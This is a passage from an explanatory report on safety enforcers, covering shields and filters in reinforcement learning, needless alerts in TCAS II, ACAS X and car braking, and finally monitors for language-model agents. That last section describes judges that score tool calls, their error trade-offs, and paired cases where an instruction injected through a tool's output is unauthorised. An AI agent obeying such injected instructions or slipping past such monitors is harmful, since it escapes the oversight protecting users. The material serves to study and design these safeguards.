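| At most 0.5% risk | Risk-budget shield | 9.44 | 0.56 | 0 |

The worst-case shield blocks the same actions under both rules, but most of the loss under the looser rule is due to the shield. If a robot trained with the additive shield averaged only 8.5, the missing 0.5 would be due to learning.

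Experiments rarely separate these losses. Most compare trained agents with and without an enforcer, and the agent without one may also be far from its best possible reward. An enforcer only removes options, so it can't raise the best achievable reward. If an agent earns more with an enforcer, as in the Pac-Man games of Jansen and colleagues, the enforcer must have helped it learn or corrected mistakes it still made after training. The safety rule may still lower the best achievable reward.

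### What a perfect filter can achieve

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a perfect safety filter, the agent can eventually earn as much as the best policy that never fails. The agent then loses no performance to over-blocking or learning, only to the safety rule itself.

As in Hsu and colleagues' account, a perfect filter replaces only unsafe actions, meaning those that could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The theorem also assumes that:

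- training starts inside the safe set;
- the environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time;
- rewards are bounded, and later rewards count for less;
- the agent uses the same filter during training and afterwards.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Write φ(*s*, *a*) for the action that the filter outputs when the agent proposes *a* in state *s*, *r* for the reward and γ for the discount factor. The best achievable value *V* of each state then satisfies one of these equations:

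- Behind the filter: *V*(*s*) = the maximum, over all actions *a*, of *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ × the average of *V* over the next states after φ(*s*, *a*)
- Under the never-fail rule: *V*(*s*) = the maximum, over safe actions *a*, of *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × the average of *V* over the next states after *a*

The agent can get any safe action executed by proposing it, and no proposal leads to an unsafe action. Both maxima are therefore over the same set of executed actions. Under the theorem's assumptions, an equation of this kind has only one solution, so the best values are equal. If a policy's reward behind the filter is within a given distance of the best possible there, it is also within that distance of the best never-fail policy's reward.

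At the junction, a perfect filter turns all three proposals into the detour. The robot then always earns 6, the most that any never-fail policy can earn, but it still loses the 4 points. Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that filtering must limit performance. They are right if the filter is compared with other policies that never fail, but not if the designer would have accepted some risk. For rules with a risk limit, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved the corresponding result about their risk-budget shield.

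The same reasoning applies to many imperfect filters. If a filter permits only some of the safe actions and replaces all others with permitted ones, the agent can still reach the best policy that uses only permitted actions. Over-blocking therefore doesn't reduce long-run performance if the filter blocks only actions that the best policy doesn't need.

The theorem shows that an algorithm with a convergence guarantee keeps that guarantee behind the filter, provided that the agent still explores enough. It doesn't limit how long learning takes, and many algorithms that use large neural networks have no convergence guarantee.

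The theorem also doesn't cover a filter added only after training. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied this problem in simulation and on a small real drone. They report that such filters often degrade performance, and that including the filter in training improves it because the agent learns to account for the corrections. In the car-following experiment by Brorholt and colleagues, agents also did much better if they trained with their shield.

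### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of safe-learning tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall.

Oh and colleagues used two approximations because nobody can compute a perfect filter for a car with at least 40 sensor readings and unknown equations of motion. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback, and required the car to come almost to a stop. The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of safety. They tried several thresholds for that estimate and kept the ones that gave high reward and few violations.

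They compared these with two agents that had no filter. One used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and its episodes ended at any violation. The other used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected number of violations below a set limit. They trained each method five times per task.

The agents with the rollout-based filter never committed a violation, even during training. Those with the value-based filter committed some, but fewer than either unfiltered agent. In the Goal task, the filtered agents and the SAC agent ended with about the same reward, and the CPO agent took much longer to reach it. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more reward than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near the wall caused many crashes during unfiltered exploration, and that the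 filter let the agent spend this time on useful driving.

So a filter needn't be perfect to avoid a visible loss of performance. But the tests provide little evidence of how much the rule itself reduces performance, because the reward also strongly discouraged violations. The SAC agent could earn nothing more after one. The result would probably have been different if the task had rewarded the car for cutting through the wall.

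The comparison of learning speeds also leaves out the work of building the filter. The fallback took 2 million simulated steps to train, while the driving agents in the main comparison trained for 100,000 steps in one task and 150,000 in the other. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks in the same environment, which would spread that work across them.

### How the type of correction affects learning

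Krasowski and colleagues gave all their enforcers the same safe set, so the differences between them come mostly from how each one corrects an unsafe action. They trained five learning algorithms, with ten runs each, to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated drone in gusts of bounded strength. All the enforcers prevented every safety violation.

The results were mostly similar for the pendulum but differed for the drone. The table gives the average reward in test flights after training, with the intervention rate in brackets. Rewards closer to zero are better. Replacement here means executing a random verified action.

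| Algorithm | Replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) |
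| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |

Without a penalty, replacement performed better than projection for every algorithm except PPO with continuous actions. Masking performed better than both with TD3 but worse than both with continuous PPO. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking requires the permitted actions to form a box centred on the full range, so it may exclude safe actions that the other methods allow.

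Agents often performed better with an enforcer than without one. Without one, the agents trained with continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC earned between −0.86 and −0.90 and broke the safety rule almost constantly. The agent trained with discrete PPO learned to fly safely without an enforcer and earned −0.11, the same as it did with replacement and a penalty. Neither result shows that an enforcer reduces performance, but the task was to hold the drone steady, which rarely conflicts with keeping it safe.

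The action an agent learns from after a correction can affect performance more than whether the enforcer uses replacement or projection. When Krasowski and colleagues trained discrete PPO on the replacement actions instead of its own proposals, its reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42 and its intervention rate rose from 2% to 82%. The safe set was the same in both cases, so a designer who saw only the 82% might wrongly conclude that the enforcer was too strict.

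Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection also places the drone at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions may remain at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the drone may have almost no choice of action left.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses the other problem, which it calls action aliasing. Suppose the enforcer limits a robot to 2 metres per second, but the best speed is 1. If the agent proposes 3 or 5 metres per second, the enforcer reduces either to 2, and the reward is the same. An agent that proposes 5 therefore can't learn from the reward that 3 is closer to the best speed.

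Markgraf and colleagues compared treating projection as part of the environment during training, as Oh and colleagues do, with building it into the agent's policy as a final layer. They proved that the best achievable values are the same for both designs under mild assumptions. But the final layer passes back no information about changes that projection cancels, so aliasing disrupted learning more in that design. With suitable penalties, the final-layer design matched or beat the environment design in a range of environments. The training method can therefore reduce performance even when the enforcer blocks nothing unnecessarily.

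### Penalties for interventions

A penalty can give the agent the missing information. If the penalty grows with the size of the correction, proposing 5 metres per second is penalised more than proposing 3, and the agent learns to move towards the permitted range. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often did better than those with constant penalties or none. In Krasowski and colleagues' drone task, even a constant penalty gave the best average results, though it didn't help every algorithm.

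In principle, a penalty needn't reduce the best achievable reward. If the agent can predict the filter's output, it can propose that action itself and avoid the penalty while earning the same reward. This doesn't work when the agent can't predict the filter's output.

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found it difficult to tune the penalty for safety interventions in a simulated task where a robot had to reach the correct button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention made no difference. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent prioritized avoiding interventions over everything else, and its task performance collapsed.

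This is probably because the agent often couldn't predict an intervention. Each of its actions lasted several time steps, while the shield checked for danger at every step. The shield also had each obstacle's exact position, whereas the agent had only distance readings. Suppose a short route earns a reward of 9 but involves two unpredictable interventions, and a long route earns 6 with none. With a penalty of 1 per intervention, the short route is still better, at 7, but with a penalty of 2 it falls to 5, and the agent learns to take the long route.

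Penalties can also hurt task performance. In Alshiekh and colleagues' larger grid world, only agents without a penalty found the shortest path. I would start with a small penalty and check both the task reward and the intervention rate before increasing it.

Thumm and colleagues reduced interventions without a penalty by adding an earlier check. Their shield normally lets the robot continue as long as it could still brake to a stop after the next time step. The new check covers the agent's whole action, followed by a stop. If the action might trigger emergency braking partway through, the program replaces it with a random verified action or moves its target to a nearby reachable point. The original shield stays in place, so a failure of the new check can't cause a collision.

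The experiments used a simulated robot arm working near a person, with five training runs per method. With the shield alone, emergency interventions occurred on 2.5% of the agent's steps. Either version of the early check reduced this to about 0.25%. Random replacement had no effect on task performance, and moving the target reduced it slightly. An agent that instead learned to keep interventions below a limit failed to perform the task well, even after extensive tuning.

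In four navigation tasks, moving the target also greatly reduced emergency interventions but slightly lowered reward. Random replacement helped less because it often failed to find a verified action.

The tenfold reduction counts only emergency interventions, not the actions that the early check changed. The intervention rates for other enforcers include such changes, so by that measure the total may have fallen much less or even risen. Earlier, gentler corrections would still be better than sudden stops for a person working beside the arm. Autenrieb and colleagues' drone filter made a similar trade.

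### Removing a shield after training

A designer might consider removing a shield that helps an agent learn but blocks too much afterwards. Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested this on six grid-world tasks in which the agent saw only part of its surroundings. Their shield tracks every state the agent might be in and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. It also keeps the agent out of states from which it can't reach its goal. Like other worst-case shields, it doesn't use probabilities.

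The shield made learning much easier in some tasks. In one task with static obstacles, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it had a reward to learn from. In another task, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner, safe from a moving robot, and earned −100 when 991 was possible.

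Some of this benefit could have come from the shield's better knowledge of the agent's position. Carr and colleagues therefore gave some agents the list of possible states without the shield. These agents learned faster than agents with only the raw observations, but the shield helped more.

They then trained agents with the shield for 1,000 episodes and removed it, either at once or by applying it with a gradually falling probability. Training lasted 5,000 episodes in total. The table shows the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks:

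| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield gradually lets the agent make a few mistakes and learn to avoid them, while the shield still prevents most mistakes. In the CBF-RL experiments, a penalty served the same purpose.

After the shield was gradually removed, the agents earned about as much as those that kept it, so removal preserved the benefits of shielded training but didn't noticeably recover reward lost to over-blocking. The agents still committed some violations, and 27 during training would be far too many for a robot near people. Carr and colleagues suggest removal for cases where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical. Where the rule has to hold, a more permissive shield is a better way to reduce over-blocking.

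### Comparing worst-case, probabilistic and barrier-based enforcers

There seems to be no study that compares the rewards of the same agent trained on the same task behind a worst-case shield, a probabilistic shield and a CBF. Without one, nobody can say how much each kind typically reduces task performance.

Some studies compare two kinds of enforcer. In the drone delivery demonstration described earlier, the zero-risk shield led to a lower reward than the shields that allowed some risk. Heck and colleagues compared worst-case and probabilistic shields on the same tasks, but they measured the share of choices each shield permitted rather than task performance.

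For continuous systems, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares Hamilton–Jacobi reachability filters with CBF filters on two simulated vehicles. Every filter is paired with the same main controller, and the paper measures both safety and task progress. One vehicle, described by five variables, is a small car on a race track.

They conclude that for systems with few variables, numerical reachability comes closest to the largest safe set. Control barrier functions (CBFs) derived by hand need almost no computation, but limits on acceleration and steering make them harder to design. A reachability filter that acts only at the edge of the safe set restricts the controller least in principle, but it can switch on and off repeatedly and make the vehicle move erratically. A CBF corrects more smoothly, so it may give a better ride even though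 it blocks more states.

Wang and colleagues' models contain no random disturbances, so their comparison can't show what a worst-case assumption costs relative to a probabilistic one.

A comparison of reachability filters suggests that extra caution may add few interventions. *ConDR* (2026) describes a method for training neural networks to give cautious estimates of safety, and tests it on simulated aircraft and a drone from 400 shared starting states per training run. The cautious filters had the lowest collision rates. In most tests, the share of steps on which they intervened was at most 0.5 percentage points higher than for the other filters. For the drone, it more than doubled, from 0.6% with DeepReach to 1.4%. The main controllers only flew straight, so these figures don't measure the effect on a learned task.

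A fair test of all three kinds would need a system that suits each method. A warehouse robot described by its position, speed and distance to a forklift would be simple enough for a shield's grid and a hand-derived barrier. The worst-case shield and the robust CBF would use the forklift's top speed, and the probabilistic shield would use the full distribution of its speeds, so the experimenter should know both.

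With so few variables, the experimenter could also closely approximate the best policy with no rule, the best policy that never fails and the best policy within a risk limit. These reference points would separate the performance lost to the rule from the performance lost to over-blocking. To isolate the performance lost to learning, every agent should use the same algorithm, observations and penalty. They should also use the same correction method where possible, or the test might measure the difference between replacement and projection instead.

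The enforcers would still follow different safety rules, so an agent may get more reward under a probabilistic shield simply because it permits some collisions. The experimenter should therefore run each enforcer at several settings, such as different risk limits or values of α, and report the reward together with the actual collision rate. Suppose the agent's reward was 6 with no collisions under the worst-case shield, 9 with a collision rate of 0.1% under the probabilistic shield, and 8 with a rate of 0.3% under the CBF. The probabilistic shield would be better than the CBF on both measures, but the choice between the two shields would depend on how much risk is acceptable.

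Measuring such low rates takes many test episodes. Even if an agent has no collisions during testing, showing with 95% confidence that its risk is below 0.5% requires about 600 episodes, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000.

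## How often do aircraft and vehicle safety systems intervene needlessly?

Airliners have carried collision avoidance systems for more than 30 years, so researchers can count needless interventions in normal service instead of in simulation. The current system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), follows fixed rules. Its planned successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses probabilities instead.

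Both systems advise pilots and leave the controls to them, so neither is a full enforcer. If another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS II issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory such as "climb" or "level off", which pilots are trained to follow at once. Studies of needless alerts generally count resolution advisories.

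### Fixed thresholds in TCAS II

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how TCAS II decides when to alert and which advisory to give. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and estimates how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. It alerts if both the time and the distance are small. To choose the advisory, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest rate that provides enough separation.

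*Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* (Stroeve) gives a time threshold that ranges from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude. The system needs this much warning because it is designed for a pilot who takes 5 seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of *g*. Such a pilot, told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, gains about 340 feet in 20 seconds but less than 90 feet in 10. Two aircraft within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally count as a near midair collision, so a 10-second warning would be too late for two aircraft at the same height.

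TCAS II predicts aircraft paths as straight lines, which are a poor guide to what pilots intend. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 2,400 feet per minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it is 1,200 feet below and 30 seconds from passing, the straight-line prediction puts both aircraft at the same height, because TCAS II has no data on the pilot's plan to climb only another 200 feet.

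More than 80% of TCAS II alerts arise between aircraft that are intentionally and safely separated, as Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, break down the alerts recorded around busy US airports:

| Situation | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Pilots keeping 500 feet of vertical separation by sight | 51% |
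| Airport traffic pattern | 15% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 12% |
| Controlled separation of 1,000 feet | 6% |
| Other | 16% |

The 80% figure is the share of alerts that were needless, not the share of safe encounters that triggered an alert. This share tends to be high for any system that guards against a rare event, even if few safe encounters trigger an alert. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 close passes would end in a collision, and a system alerts on all 10 and on 0.4% of the safe passes. It would give about 40 needless alerts and 10 necessary ones, so 80% of its alerts would be needless.

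Some of the needless alerts also require little of the pilots, who may only have to keep their current vertical speed after a preventive advisory. The figures describe US airspace, where separation by sight is common. Holland and colleagues note that other countries rarely use it.

### Weighing alerts against collisions in ACAS X

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs that engineers compute in advance from an MDP. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt an early version. A state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the last advisory and whether the pilot is following it. For a state *s* that is *t* seconds before the aircraft pass, the expected cost of advisory *a* is:

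- *T*ₜ(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + the average, over next states *s*′, of the lowest *T*ₜ₋₁(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *c* is the immediate cost of the advisory, and *T*₀ is the cost of a near midair collision if one occurs and zero otherwise. The computer uses dynamic programming, starting at the moment of passing and working backwards one second at a time. Kochenderfer and colleagues say the computation takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system estimates the state every second and looks up the advisory with the lowest cost.

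The pilot's response is also uncertain in the MDP. In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's version, a pilot who receives a first climb or descend advisory has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow it, so about 16% of pilots still haven't started after 10 seconds.

Rosenkrans gives example penalties of 1 for a near midair collision and 0.01 for an alert. If those were the only penalties and the decision couldn't wait, an alert would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of a near midair collision by more than 1 percentage point. Usually the decision can wait, and the alert often becomes unnecessary in the meantime. If two aircraft are at the same altitude but far apart, one will probably drift up or down before they meet, so ACAS X delays the alert until it is clear whether the pilot should climb or descend.

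ACAS X uses a calculation similar to a probabilistic shield's, but it has no risk limit. It leaves a risk in place whenever removing it would incur a larger penalty than leaving it.

### What the simulations found

Holland and colleagues ran TCAS II and ACAS X on the same simulated encounters. TCAS II left 3.6% of the near-collision risk that would exist without any system, and ACAS X left 1.48%, a reduction of 59%. ACAS X issued 59% fewer alerts overall and 28% fewer of the disruptive alerts that require a climb or descent. The paper's text gives the overall reduction in alerts as 50% in one place. When two level aircraft approached head-on, 500 feet apart vertically, TCAS II always alerted and ACAS X never did.

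Reaching that result took nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS II but ordered more climbs and descents, so counting alerts alone would have missed that they were more intrusive. The first version also reversed its own advice nearly five times as often as TCAS II. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers increased the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite.

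ACAS X issued alerts strengthening an earlier advisory 6% more often than TCAS II, because it starts with the mildest advisory that should work and strengthens it if the gap between the aircraft keeps closing. TCAS II tends to start with a strong advisory and then relax it.

The reduction in alerts may somewhat overstate ACAS X's advantage. Holland and colleagues measured it on more than 100,000 encounters from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories. That sample contains many cases where TCAS II alerted needlessly and probably few where only ACAS X would have done so.

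A later European evaluation is less vulnerable to this problem because it also used encounters generated from a statistical model of air traffic. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares TCAS II with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories, so the large reduction in alerts seems real. The safety benefit was smaller than in the American simulations, at 16% to 24% when all pilots followed their advisories. It was about 47% when one pilot didn't.

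TCAS II did better in several respects:

- It was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system, though EUROCONTROL found this difference far smaller than ACAS Xa's overall benefit.
- It alerted in 97% of very close encounters, against 85% for ACAS Xa. The encounters that ACAS Xa let pass were ones where the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from them.
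- It caused fewer vertical deviations of more than 300 feet.
- It less often gave a resolution advisory without at least 5 seconds' notice from a traffic advisory. This happened in 71 encounters with an unequipped aircraft, compared with 104 for ACAS Xa.

EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa, and European rules have allowed it since March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. But AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that no ACAS Xa system was in service in Europe yet, and that a manufacturer expects none before the 2030s. The evidence for ACAS Xa therefore comes mainly from simulation, unlike the evidence for TCAS II, which comes from real flights.

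### What the comparison can't show

TCAS II assumes one future, in which both aircraft fly straight on and pilots respond in a standard way, and adds thresholds to allow for error in that prediction. This approach can produce both needless alerts and missed dangers in the same system. TCAS II doesn't plan against an opponent, so these results don't show the effects of a worst-case assumption.

A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 showed the second problem. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crew told to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction and descended too. Kochenderfer and colleagues say TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had detected this and reversed its advice to the complying crew. A worst-case shield would have had to allow for a pilot who disobeys.

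Pilots' responses also affect the outcome more than the choice of system does. In Stroeve's simulations of aircraft on course for a near-collision, variation in how pilots responded was typically the largest source of remaining risk for both systems. In one ACAS Xa encounter, a pilot's slow response caused a near-collision that didn't happen when the pilot ignored the advisory.

Stroeve also found that the usual way of validating these systems can understate the risk. Analysts often simulate an encounter without altimeter errors and add the errors to the final separation afterwards, but an error can change which advisory the pilots receive. When Stroeve included the errors in the simulation itself, the estimated probability of a near-collision in encounters with horizontal turns rose by 6% for TCAS II and 63% for ACAS Xa. Engineers may have tuned ACAS Xa to perform well under the simpler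 method, which could explain its larger increase.

### Checking ACAS X against the worst case

A table optimised for average performance can contain bad advice for rare situations that ordinary simulation may never reach. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou searched their version exhaustively, using the model's probabilities. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near-collision was about 1 in 1,400, and it fell to about 1 in 43 million if the pilot always reacted immediately.

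They also found that the system gave no advisory in some states where a near-collision was imminent. This happened when two level aircraft were within 100 feet vertically and less than about 12 seconds apart. The system stayed silent because an alert that late is less likely to help but still carries a penalty. The probability of entering such a state was at most 0.3%. A δ-shield with δ below 1 could also permit giving no advisory in these states, if even the best advisory would barely reduce the risk.

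In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) left out the probabilities. They defined a forbidden zone around the other aircraft, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet above and below it. They then proved which advisories keep an aircraft out of the zone for every pilot response that counts as compliance, assuming the other aircraft holds its course. A climb advisory counts as safe only if the weakest permitted climb avoids the zone.

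Comparing these safe regions with the ACAS X table revealed states where the advice could lead into the zone. In a later comparison of about 649 billion states, the same group found the advice safe in 97.7% of them, leaving about 15 billion counterexamples. The count gives rare and common states equal weight, so it doesn't measure the share of real advisories that are dangerous. The proof also doesn't cover encounters in which the other aircraft turns or changes its rate of climb.

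Used this way, a worst-case analysis causes no needless alerts because it runs before the system flies. Engineers can decide which counterexamples are likely enough to justify changing the table.

### When fewer alerts mean less protection

Designers can also reduce needless alerts by switching the system off where such alerts are most common. TCAS II gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent or 1,100 feet in a climb. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) explains that these limits were a compromise to minimise nuisance alerts near the ground.

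On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an army helicopter below that limit, and 67 people died. As designed, TCAS II gave the airliner's crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to climb. In simulations for the accident investigation, lowering the limit to 300 feet for ACAS Xa reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%.

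Wagner doesn't say how many extra needless alerts the lower limit would cause, and pilots care about that. Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, showed low-altitude scenarios to 12 pilots. All 12 wanted the limit lowered, provided nuisance alerts didn't rise drastically, and some warned that losing trust in the system would be "a disaster". The scenarios contained only genuine threats, and the pilots knew that the Washington collision had prompted the study, so the study probably overstates pilots' support for a lower limit.

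The US Federal Aviation Administration treats both missing and false resolution advisories as serious errors, but considers missing ones worse. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, lists a missing advisory as "hazardous" and a false one as "major", which is one level lower.

### Systems that take the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters repeatedly predicts the path of an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over from the pilot only when the recovery is about to become impossible. The filters that test a fallback by simulation work on the same principle.

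Its developers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. This ranking also leaves little room for a safety margin. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height each second, so starting the recovery two seconds earlier would make the system take over 250 metres higher. The US Air Force has fitted the system since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. That figure is good evidence that late intervention can work, but it doesn't measure how often the system has acted needlessly.

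Automatic emergency braking in cars is harder to get right, because the system has to recognise obstacles from cameras and radar instead of looking up terrain on a map. The US safety standard adopted in 2024 includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. The system must not add more than 0.25 *g* of braking in either test.

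Passing these tests rules out two well-known mistakes, but it can't show that a car rarely brakes needlessly. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes for fewer than 1 in 10,000 steel plates, a tester would need to drive it over plates about 30,000 times without it braking once.

Driver complaints give a rough idea of how often cars brake needlessly. In 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of emergency braking with nothing in the way, or about one complaint for every 6,100 cars. The number of false activations is probably much higher, since most drivers who experience one won't report it. Nobody can convert the complaints into a rate per mile without knowing how many activations go unreported.

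### How people respond to needless alerts

*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. A pilot who treated TCAS II this way would ignore four advisories in five. Training discourages this, and all the pilots in Rorie and Sadler's study said they would have followed every advisory they were shown, but pilots may act differently on a busy approach.

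Even a modest loss of compliance can outweigh better detection. If a system warns of 99% of dangers and pilots obey 80% of its warnings, about 79% of dangers get a response. If it warns of only 95% of dangers but pilots obey 95% of its warnings, about 90% get a response.

Drivers can also turn a system off. When researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked cars brought to dealerships for service, front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane-keeping and lane-departure systems were on in only 51%. Annoyance is a likely reason for the difference, because lane systems react to everyday driving, such as drifting over a line on an empty road, whereas emergency braking rarely activates. The survey didn't test this directly, and drivers may also think that a front collision is the greater danger.

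## How often do enforcers for language-model agents block harmless actions?

Published figures vary widely. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the enforcer for a coding agent blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. In an experiment by Ray, a strict enforcer blocked 78% of all calls an agent made, most of them probably harmless.

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as send email or transfer money. Each call includes details such as the recipient and the amount. An enforcer for such an agent rarely has the list of states or the transition probabilities that a shield uses. How often the enforcer errs depends largely on whether code can check the rule exactly.

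### Exact rules and judged rules

Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. It must not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in a day, send anything after the user revokes its access, or email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. For the first two rules, the enforcer only needs a running total and a record of whether the user has revoked access. The third rule needs a judge that can make mistakes, such as a language model.

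Like worst-case shields, exact checks suit rules that can be broken within a finite stretch of behaviour. Ray proves that an enforcer can apply such a rule with no false interventions and no missed violations if it can always compute whether the next call would break the rule. This works for a spending cap, but not for a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because the enforcer would have to allow or block each payment before knowing whether a confirmation will follow.

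*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) summarises several existing enforcers. AgentSpec lets developers write rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. Progent uses a programmable policy to restrict which tools an agent may call and how it may call them. Such rules typically refuse transfers above a certain amount or require the user's approval before a deletion.

Other enforcers start from a policy written in ordinary language. In GuardAgent, a second agent turns the policy into checking code and runs it. The code gives the same answer every time, but the second agent may have misread the policy. ShieldAgent converts policy documents into a network of rules with probabilities attached and checks sequences of actions against it. Both can make the errors of a fallible judge, according to Ray's analysis.

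### The trade-off for a fixed judge

A judge typically gives each call a risk score, and the enforcer blocks calls that score above a threshold. Suppose a judge gives only three scores, with these invented frequencies:

| Score | Share of harmless calls | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| High | 5% | 60% |

If the enforcer blocks only high-scoring calls, it blocks 5% of harmless calls and misses 40% of violations. If it also blocks medium-scoring calls, it blocks 20% of harmless calls and misses 10% of violations. To miss only 5%, it would also have to block a random half of the low-scoring calls. Nearly all of those are harmless, so the share of harmless calls blocked would triple to 60%.

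Ray describes the whole trade-off as a curve:

- roc(β) = the lowest false-intervention rate of any rule that uses the judge's score and misses at most a share β of violations

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best rule based on a judge's scores first blocks the calls whose scores are most common among violations relative to harmless calls. A designer using this rule can choose how to trade missed violations against blocked harmless calls, but reducing one without increasing the other takes a better judge or more information.

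More context helps only if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical calls and text. In one case of each pair, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which the agent had no authority to obey. A judge that received only the call could do no better than chance. When Ray supplied the context, a judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and gave the two cases equal scores in the rest.

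An enforcer may also withhold information that its judge needs. Im tested enforcers on simulated customer service, where a language model acted as the judge and checked the evidence before any change to the database. To save space, the enforcer passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. In the retail tests, 59% of tool outputs were longer than that. In one episode, the order's status began at character 950, so the judge could not confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. The enforcer then ended the episode. The enforcers in this study did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

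### How small error rates add up

If an enforcer wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false intervention in a harmless task of *n* calls is:

- 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If an enforcer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 10% in a task of 10 harmless calls, 39% in a task of 50 and 87% in a task of 200. Real errors probably cluster, since an enforcer that misreads one call will often misread similar calls in the same task. Fewer tasks would then be affected, but each of those would have several calls blocked.

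The risk of missing a violation also adds up across calls, like the delivery robot's risk across its 100 junctions. To keep the chance of any violation in a 50-call task below 5%, the simplest method in Ray's paper divides that 5% equally, allowing each call a 0.1% chance.

### Calibrating the threshold

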